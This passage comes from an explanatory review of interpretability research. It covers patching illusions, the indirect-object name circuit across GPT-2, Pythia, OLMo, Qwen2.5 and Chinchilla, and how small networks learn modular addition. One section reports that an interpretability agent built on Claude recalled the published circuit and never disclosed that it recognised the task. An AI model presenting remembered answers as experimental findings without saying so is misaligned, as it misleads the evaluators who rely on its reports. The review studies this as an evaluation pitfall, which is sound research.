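where a and b are the component's activations on the two sentences. If the output changes as though the information had changed, it is tempting to conclude that the model stores the information along v.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this conclusion can be wrong. Suppose one direction varies with the input but has no effect on later layers, and another could affect later layers but normally stays constant. Patching along the sum of the two uses the difference in the first direction to change the second, which affects later layers through a path the model doesn't normally use.

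Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Normally, only the third unit carries the input to the output. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the sum of the first two units changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the same effect on the output as changing the third unit to 5, although it leaves that unit unchanged.

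In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues studied the layer 8 MLP, which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the task. They used distributed alignment search to train a direction in this MLP so that patching that direction would switch the position signal. The patch reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP didn't reduce the logit difference at all. They could also find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is weak evidence about what the MLP had learned.

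The same method worked well in the residual stream after layer 8. Patching the direction it found there reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the average preference. After a similar removal, the reduction was 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, since everything passed on at that position must go through it, and checking more than a direction's effect on the output.

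In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" because they think such directions reflect real facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that good explanations can fail the removal test. They apply the test to the toy network's third unit, which does carry the signal, and calculate that only 20% of the patch's effect survives.

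That calculation depends on the length of the direction being patched. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues patch along the shortened version. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the full effect remains. But the full effect also remains for the supposedly illusory direction when it is rescaled, so the test doesn't distinguish the two in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial there, because it depends on the coordinates used to describe the hidden units.

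The stronger objection concerns GPT-2, where the MLP patch made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find anything, since the logit difference can fall by a large percentage without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that moves the model halfway toward the other answer matters even if it can't change the answer alone. They also concede that the layer might contain two directions whose effects normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely as a general explanation, because it would mean that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components has a hidden role.

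The two groups agree on where GPT-2 small keeps the position signal. Wu and colleagues' own search succeeded about 70% of the time in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% of the time in the MLP layer. They also found that no single attention head in layer 8 was enough.

### AI systems that already know the answer

The name circuit has become a standard test for AI systems that do interpretability research, because researchers can compare a system's conclusions with the published ones. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such a system on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The system received the heads in a circuit, ran its own experiments and described what each head does. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged whether the descriptions matched the published roles.

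When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name circuit without any experiments, it listed the heads by number and role. It got all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads right, but wrongly included 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate token heads. GPT-5 also showed signs of recalling the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task.

The system used the experimental results to some extent, as well as its memory. When Haklay and colleagues mixed those results with randomly shuffled ones, its accuracy dropped substantially once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. Still, reproducing the published account of this circuit does not show that the system could have discovered the circuit itself.

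Another test, which needs no published answer, swaps the weights of two heads and measures how much the model's predictions change. Heads that do the same job should be nearly interchangeable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published grouping of the name circuit's heads scored 0.21, while random groupings scored −0.28. This is modest but independent support for the original head types.

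## The name circuit in larger models

GPT-2 medium has about 355 million parameters, nearly three times as many as GPT-2 small. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick repeated the path-patching analysis on it and found all the original types of head, from those that detect the repeated name to the movers that copy the other name. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in all 1,000 test sentences.

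The biggest difference is in the negative mover head. In GPT-2 small, the negative heads lower the logit of the right name. In GPT-2 medium, head 19.1 attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model choose the right one. In path patching, it was the most important head for the logit difference. It is also influenced by a mostly different set of earlier heads than the ordinary movers are. GPT-2 medium therefore suppresses the repeated name in two ways, by steering the movers away from it and by lowering its logit directly.

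By tracing which heads affect which, the researchers confirmed the component types and much of the algorithm. They did not repeat the faithfulness and completeness tests. They also did not separate the position signal from the token signal, so the inhibition heads may pass on different information than they do in GPT-2 small.

### Reusing the circuit to name colours

Merullo and colleagues also looked for the circuit in a different task. Each prompt gives one solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

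They compared the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. Of the 32 such heads across the two tasks, 25 (78%) were important in both. The name task also used three inhibition heads and the negative mover. The colour task instead used three "content gatherer" heads, which bring information about the question to the last token. The overlap was much smaller when the model had to complete a date range with a plausible end year. Only 3 of the 18 components in that circuit belonged to the name circuit.

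The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention between the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy to 93.7% without causing any new mistakes.

The researchers had to know the right answer to do this, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 medium could solve the task by itself, but it does test how the heads interact. Changing only the negative mover raised accuracy to 78.1%, which is unsurprising because that head makes the model less likely to output whatever it attends to. Changing only the inhibition heads, which work mainly by changing what other heads attend to, raised it to 81.5%. As the name circuit predicts, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right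 answer roughly tripled. The name circuit thus predicted the effect of an intervention in a different task, though not what the unmodified model would answer.

For the two largest GPT-2 models, the researchers ran only the first stage of path patching, which finds the heads that write directly to the logits. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten most important heads for names were also among the ten most important for colours. In GPT-2 XL, none were, although four of the ten name heads acted as movers in both tasks. The larger models therefore had the same type of component, but the two tasks did not consistently share their most important heads.

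### Pythia: the same algorithm with changing heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looked for circuits in the Pythia models, which differ from GPT-2 in design and training data. The study used an automated method to estimate how much each connection matters, then kept the fewest connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. It covered models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training.

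For the name task, they also checked the algorithm. They used path patching to measure how much of the effect at each step came from the expected types of head:

1. How much of the heads' direct effect on the logits comes from name movers and copy suppression heads?
2. How much of the earlier heads' effect on the name movers comes from S-inhibition heads?
3. How much of the effect on the S-inhibition heads comes from induction and duplicate token heads?

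The first share was above 70%, and the others were generally above 50%. All three stayed fairly stable after the circuit formed, even though individual heads changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, for example, head 4.6 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, but the model kept solving the task.

This is good evidence that the algorithm carries over, because it tests the intermediate steps as well as the output. A head counted as an S-inhibition head only if it carried a position signal whose removal made the name movers attend less to the right name. But the evidence has gaps. At some steps, heads of no known type may account for almost half of the effect. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit has no duplicate token heads. The 70-million-parameter model never learns the task, so the claim about the algorithm covers only models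 with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues measured the performance of the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models but did not look for circuits in them, because that would have taken too much compute.

In Pythia, earlier parts of the model predict both names, and copy suppression heads suppress the name that appears more often, which helps with the task. The negative mover head also helps in GPT-2 medium, but not in GPT-2 small. So we can't predict whether a copy suppression head helps with this task just from knowing that a model has one.

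Larger models tended to have more components in their name circuits (a correlation of 0.72). Tigges and colleagues found that larger models used more attention heads for each role, rather than more specialised heads.

### Do different models depend on different heads?

Xu (2026) disputes that the name circuit carries over between model families in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. Xu studied three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP parameters for each token. Xu selected heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with averages and measured how often the right name was still the model's top prediction.

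| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before ablation | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Change without previous token heads | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Change without name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Change without S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head matters most in each model. Xu concludes that the same method for finding circuits works across models, but that the circuit itself differs.

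Part of the disagreement comes from using top-prediction accuracy, the kind of measure that lowered GPT-2 small's score in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit. OLMoE ranked some other word above both names in about 41% of prompts, so an ablation could raise its accuracy without improving its choice between the names. Removing its S-inhibition heads hardly changed accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads matter in OLMoE too by the measure that Wang and colleagues used.

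Self-repair in GPT-2 small also makes it less surprising that removing Pythia's name movers alone did no harm. When Xu removed Pythia's name movers and S-inhibition heads together, the logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, meaning the model preferred the wrong name.

The 82-point drop from removing Pythia's previous token heads is harder to reconcile with the original account, in which these heads play a minor role. They may be doing something different in Pythia, or the model may need them for so much else that removing them causes general damage. Group ablation can't settle this because it doesn't show which heads pass information to which. Xu's prompts also may not be closely comparable with the original ones, since GPT-2 small preferred the right name only 57% of the time on them, far less often than in the original study.

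If models of different sizes share an algorithm, a small model's circuit should help researchers find the larger model's. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried this by learning a mapping from each component's importance in one model to component importance in another. They scored the predicted circuits by average faithfulness over many circuit sizes.

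When the name circuit in the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model was predicted from the 1-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.35 with a mapping trained on the name task and 0.31 with a mapping trained only on other tasks. A random mapping scored 0.25. But searching the larger model directly scored only 0.28, and so did a control that scrambled the small model's importance scores. The name task is therefore weak evidence for transfer. The evidence is stronger for subtraction, where a mapping trained on other tasks scored 0.49 and the scrambled control scored 0.25. Shao and colleagues found that transfer weakened when the two models differed more in size, and was much weaker in the Qwen2.5 family.

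### Multiple choice in Chinchilla 70B

The largest model in this line of work is Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at the company (2023) studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, and in particular how it gets from the right answer to the matching letter. They did not look for the name circuit. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter only 26% of the time, about chance, compared with 68% for the 70-billion-parameter version, so there was no smaller Chinchilla circuit to compare with.

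Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. The researchers calculated how much each head and MLP layer contributed directly to the logit of the right letter, relative to the average for the four letters. 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. The researchers then patched all 45 from a prompt with one right answer into a prompt with a different one. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the new answer, so the methods worked at this size.

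Some of the heads resemble parts of the name circuit. "Correct letter" heads attend from the last token to the label of the right answer and copy it, much as name movers copy a name. Content gatherer heads, chiefly 24.18, attend to the text of the right answer and direct the correct letter heads to its label. Merullo and colleagues took the term "content gatherer" from this work. Other components are much less general. Some heads attend mostly to one letter whatever the answer is, and most of the MLP layers contribute strongly only when the answer is one or two particular letters.

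Lieberum and colleagues went on to test whether their explanation held for new inputs. They suspected that the correct letter heads look for "the Nth item in a list", whatever its label. First they compressed the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions, which is enough to keep four labels equally far apart, and found no loss of performance on ordinary questions. Then they changed the prompts:

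- With different separators between the answers, or without the introductory sentence, the compressed heads worked about as well as before.
- With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, they recovered only a third to a half of the loss, the measure of prediction error.
- With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the correct letter heads seemed not to contribute at all.

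The heads therefore represent something like a position in a list, but also something specific to A, B, C and D. An explanation based only on ordinary questions would have predicted the model's behaviour with new punctuation but not with new labels. Even on the original questions, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. They called their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory".

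### Does attention design matter more than size?

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the design of a model's attention layers affects how hard it is to analyse more than its size does, although larger models are usually expected to be harder. In Pythia, as in GPT-2, every attention head has its own queries, keys and values. The Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. This saves memory when the model generates text. The largest Qwen2.5 model in the comparison has 28 query heads per layer and four sets of keys and values, so seven query heads share each set.

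Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to cause 80% of the possible damage. The tasks were choosing the right name, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens (induction), and recalling facts. For fact recall, Venkatesh used both the facts each model knew and the smaller set that every model in its family knew.

| Model | Names | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
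|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-160M did worse than chance on the induction test, so its figure there means little. The Qwen2.5 models break after far fewer removals on most of these tests, and on the name task, size makes little difference within either family. This is consistent with the finding by Tigges and colleagues that circuits grow with model size, because they counted the components needed to reproduce the behaviour, and a circuit with many components can still fail when it loses one.

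However, these counts are not directly comparable. Removing one set of values in Qwen2.5 disables all six or seven query heads that share it, while a removal in Pythia disables one head. Breaking the name task takes seven query heads in Qwen2.5-7B and three in Pythia-6.9B, so counting query heads reverses the comparison, as it does for the two smaller pairs. The difference in heads per removal can't explain the largest gaps on facts, such as 1 removal against 93.

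A more serious problem is that in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the same group of heads in layer 0, the first layer, is the most important for both names and facts. Every later layer depends on this layer's output, so removing these heads may damage the model's text processing in general. Venkatesh found that removing a random head from a middle layer did no harm, but this doesn't show what removing other heads from layer 0 would do.

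Evidence from other models makes general damage plausible. Xu asked OLMo 1B to continue ordered sequences such as the days of the week. Removing five selected heads, mostly in the first layer, lowered its accuracy by 81 points, but removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 57.5 points on average. Venkatesh also set the values to zero, which can do more damage than replacing them with an average. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) compares the two methods on all the first-layer heads of a model doing a different task. On synthetic text, zeroing the heads reduced the model's score by 1.78, half of its normal value, while replacing them with their average output at each position reduced it by only 0.14. On natural text the gap was smaller, with reductions of 2.28 from zeroing and 1.69 from averaging.

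The Pythia models' baseline logit differences on the name task were also low, between 0.29 and 0.55, so the right name was at most about 1.7 times as probable as the wrong one. Xu measured 4.00 for Pythia 1B on other sentences, which makes the right name about 55 times as probable. A circuit is hard to locate when the model barely shows the behaviour. Venkatesh also ranked the heads using only 20 sentences. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, removing the top head reduced the logit difference by 198% of its baseline in that ranking, but by 137.5% in a separate check.

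The figures for the same model's factual recall also conflict. The results table gives one removal, as above, but the text gives eight. The text also describes a sudden change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after which facts depend on a single bottleneck. If one removal is correct, the count shows no such change, although the most important head moves from layer 4 to layer 0.

Even if all the numbers were right, the comparison could not isolate the effect of attention design. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, training methods and tokenization. The prompts for facts also differed, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen2.5 answering questions. A proper test would train matched models with and without grouped-query attention. For names, the study reaches only the first level of confirmation. Ablation identifies heads that matter in Qwen2.5,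 but Venkatesh did not test whether they detect a repeated name, suppress it or copy the other one.

Venkatesh also found that the same heads mattered in Qwen2.5 for easier and harder facts, and suggests that monitoring tools built on such circuits would behave consistently across inputs. Rai and colleagues found less stability in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B on entity binding, a different task in which a model keeps track of which things belong together. On one version of the task, the circuit found for that version reproduced 93% of the model's performance, while a circuit found on another version reproduced only 39%.

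## How a small network learns modular addition

Modular addition has few enough questions for researchers to check every one, unlike the name task. Adding two numbers modulo P means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by P. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. With P = 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 50 = 37 because 150 − 113 = 37.

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task. It reads "a b =" and, at the "=" token, outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. Its residual stream has 128 dimensions, its MLP layer has 512 neurons, and it has no layer normalisation. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 pairs, or about 3,800, and the researchers tested the network on the rest. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss.

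The network soon got every training pair right while still doing badly on the rest. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this kind of late jump, known as grokking, in 2022. Nanda and colleagues reverse engineered the finished network, then used what they found to track what was happening before the jump.

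### Adding by rotating

The algorithm places the numbers around a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding b rotates this point by a further angle wb. Adding 113 makes k full turns, so a sum has the same angle as its remainder after division by 113. For example, 150 and 37 have the same angle.

The network does this in four steps:

1. The embedding represents each number by its coordinates on the circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa).
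2. The attention and MLP layers combine the coordinates of the two numbers into those of their sum:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights compare the sum with every candidate answer c:
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
4. The network repeats this at several frequencies and adds up the results, with a weight α for each frequency:
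   logit(c) ≈ Σ α cos(w(a+b−c))

The second step is the difficult one because the network has to multiply a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. The third step also contains products, but cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each candidate c, so the network can store them in its weights. The cosine in the last step reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would come extremely close. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five, which they call its key frequencies. This table shows the cosines for 100 + 50, giving every frequency the same weight:

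| Frequency k | c = 37 (right) | c = 38 | c = 45 | c = 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.967 | 1.395 | 2.590 |

At frequency 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, so a little noise could make the network choose it over the right answer, 37. Frequency 35 rules out 45 by placing it almost opposite 37 on the circle. The neighboring answer 38 gets a total of about −1.97. The strongest wrong answers, 21 and 53, are each 16 away from 37 and get only about half its total score.

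### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Nanda and colleagues first noticed the algorithm because so much of the network was periodic. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the embeddings. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a non-negligible size, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. Attention patterns, neurons and logits also repeated at these frequencies.

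The output weights match the third step closely. The matrix that converts the 512 neurons into logits depends almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Along each direction, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' output. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms are 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) and −43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), which nearly match the identity in the second step.

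They also fitted the formula in the fourth step to all 1.44 million logits, 113 for each pair of numbers. With only five adjustable coefficients, it explained 95% of the variance. When they replaced the network's logits with the formula's, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The improvement is too small to matter in practice, but it suggests that the unexplained 5% is mostly noise rather than a missing part of the algorithm.

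Most individual neurons were also simple. For 433 of the 512, a second-degree polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Replacing these neurons with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

The remaining evidence comes from removing frequencies. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP layer's output halved the loss. Removing just those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

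This explanation is more complete than any available for the name circuit, but how the neurons multiply is still mostly unexplained. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero and does not resemble multiplication.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a simpler network with no attention, trained to add modulo 23, can multiply waves. Each neuron receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Squaring a sum u + v gives u² + 2uv + v², which contains the product uv. ReLU has a similar effect because it equals half of x plus half of |x|, and |x| rises on both sides of zero, as x² does. When the researchers replaced ReLU with |x| or x² after training, accuracy stayed at 100%. With x or x³, which have no symmetric part, it fell to about 4%, roughly chance.

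A neuron's output also contains unwanted terms, which depend on where its wave starts. In a network with many neurons, the starting points spread evenly around the circle and most of these terms cancel. In a proof by He and colleagues for an idealised network that uses squaring neurons and represents every frequency equally, the only remaining errors are false peaks at a + a and b + b, half as high as the peak at the right answer. For 100 + 50 modulo 113, the false peaks would be at 87 and 100.

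### What happens before the jump

Nanda and colleagues used their ablations to define two "progress measures," which track the algorithm's development throughout training, even before test accuracy improves.

Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only the constant term and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. If it is low, the rotation algorithm alone is enough to give the right answers.

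Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. This loss is high if the network depends on rotation, because the removal takes out most of the information rotation uses, but low if the network has memorised the pairs, because memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
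| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network gradually shifts from memorised answers to rotation, even on the training pairs, but test loss does not reflect this change. The key frequencies alone already give better answers by then, so what remains of the memorised solution must be spoiling the answers on unseen pairs. Test loss drops once weight decay has removed these remnants, which means the jump in accuracy comes after the network has built the algorithm.

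Weight decay favours rotation because rotation solves the task with smaller weights than memorization needs. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization, and they took much longer to grok when it was weak. With enough training data, the losses on training and unseen pairs fell together, with no delay.

He and colleagues describe the timing slightly differently from Nanda and colleagues. Their network, trained on 75% of the pairs, memorised them and then generalised in two stages. Most of the fall in test loss happened in the first stage, when the weights were still growing while weight decay pruned the unneeded frequencies. Weight decay became dominant only in the second stage, slowly raising test accuracy the rest of the way. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the weights were already shrinking during circuit formation. Both groups agree that memorisation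 comes first and that weight decay helps the network reach the general solution.

The progress measures also have a practical limitation. Both depend on the key frequencies of the finished network, so researchers can calculate them only in hindsight. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task. (Pretrained language models also represent numbers with sines and cosines, but they learn addition alongside everything else.)

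Different training runs end up with different key frequencies. He et al. trace this to the random starting weights, which contain a little of every frequency. Within each neuron, the frequencies grow separately at first. A frequency grows faster if it starts out larger and if the phase of the neuron's output weights is already close to twice the phase of its input weights. A small early advantage grows exponentially until a single frequency dominates the neuron. They proved this for neurons that square their input and have small starting weights.

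That explains which frequency wins, assuming the network learns frequencies at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network capable of adding with waves won't necessarily learn to do so in training, and that some earlier theory assumed waves from the outset. The paper instead tries to derive them from the statistics of the training data, using a two-layer network trained with some deliberately wrong labels.

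### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the rotation algorithm the clock and showed that very similar networks can learn a different one. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to give every token the same weight, which prevents attention from multiplying inputs together. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy.

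The network with fixed attention averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The average of the two input points lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on a single line through the centre, so the network can compute the sum from the line the average falls on. The regions nearest to each line look like pairs of opposite pizza slices.

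Points on either side of the centre can belong to the same sum, so the network has to ignore the sign. It does this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily. The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t then converts the half-angle w(a+b)/2 into the full angle. The resulting logits differ from the clock's by one factor:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

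The extra factor makes the pizza unreliable when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one can be close together on another. For 100 + 50 modulo 113, frequency 35 would contribute almost nothing to a pizza because the factor is 0.04, but frequency 52 would contribute at nearly full strength because the two numbers are next to each other on that circle.

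Zhong and colleagues analyzed the network with fixed attention by keeping one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the resulting logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. With only one of its circles, the network got 32.8% of sums right and failed at particular distances between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, and the network with ordinary attention got 100%.

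Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between these two extremes. Networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks appeared to use both algorithms at once, on different circles.

Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers passed the test for circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The test required the four main components of the embeddings to match waves almost perfectly, so some networks that failed may still have used circles in part. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later work. Even on a task this simple, perfect accuracy on every possible input doesn't show which algorithm a network uses.

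### From addition to permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements. Another is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. If networks used the same algorithm for both, the findings on addition would be a special case of a much more general result.

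Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that they do. Mathematicians can represent each element a of a group by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In their proposed algorithm, the network stores these matrices in its embeddings, multiplies them in its MLP layer, and scores each candidate c by

trace(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

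where the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal and c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. When c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues trained their main network, which had a single MLP layer and no attention, on the permutation group S5. The traces for two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and using only those traces reduced the test loss by 70%. They also found that the choice of representations, and the order in which networks learned them, varied between random seeds. They took this as evidence for a weak form of universality, in which networks share a general algorithm but not the particular circuits that implement it.

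Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron sorted the permutations into classes called cosets, such as the permutations that put object 5 in first place. The researchers found no matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case in which the "matrix" is a single number, 1 or −1.

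One such neuron adds a number that depends on the first permutation to a number that depends on the second. The sum is zero if and only if the combined permutation puts object 5 in first place. Other neurons test other combinations of object and place, and the 25 results together identify any element of S5. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so a neuron's output can be zero even when the numbers don't cancel. The network therefore needs extra neurons with the signs reversed.

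This account predicts the effects of several changes to the network. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons should do no harm, because they still cancel in the same cases, and average accuracy across 128 networks stayed at 100%. Reversing only one reduced it to 0%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because the neurons then respond to negative sums too, and the loss did fall. Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix multiplication explanation would not have predicted this improvement. They also show that a network that counts shared cosets would produce logits that correlate with the traces, so the fit reported by Chughtai and colleagues is consistent with both explanations.

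In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the two earlier accounts each described part of the same structure. The neurons do use matrix representations, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, but they apply them to a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For permutations of four objects, for example, these vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Because the matrices rearrange a finite set of vectors, they also sort the permutations into cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed.

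Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. Given a network's weights and an explanation of them, a program calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. The explanation is useful if the program runs faster than trying every input and the guarantee is close to the true accuracy. They trained 100 networks on S5, and their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. The coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0%.

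That zero is not strong evidence against cosets, because whoever translates an informal explanation into a program may do it too pessimistically, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset explanation cannot apply, and the results still pointed in the same direction, which is a more serious problem for the earlier work. An explanation can therefore pass several well-chosen interventions and still be wrong. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their own networks, and they learned that the other half was different because the proofs failed.

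### One algorithm behind the variants?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that clocks, pizzas and coset circuits all follow the same general plan. The plan resembles using the Chinese remainder theorem to find a number from its remainders. For example, because 91 = 7 × 13, a number's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 determine its value modulo 91. If those remainders are 3 and 10, the value must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and 10 is the only value in both.

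A prime such as 113 has no factors to use in this way. But a neuron with a given frequency responds to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. For 100 + 50, frequency 14 narrows the answer to numbers such as 29, 37, 45 and 53. Frequency 35 eliminates 29 and 45, and frequency 52 counts strongly against 53.

This view also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that this number needs to grow only logarithmically with P. By their formula, when P is 113, four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer's score ahead of every other answer's by more than 10% of the right answer's score. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly logarithmically across a wide range of P. When P was 66, which is not prime, networks preferred frequencies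 that match exact cosets.

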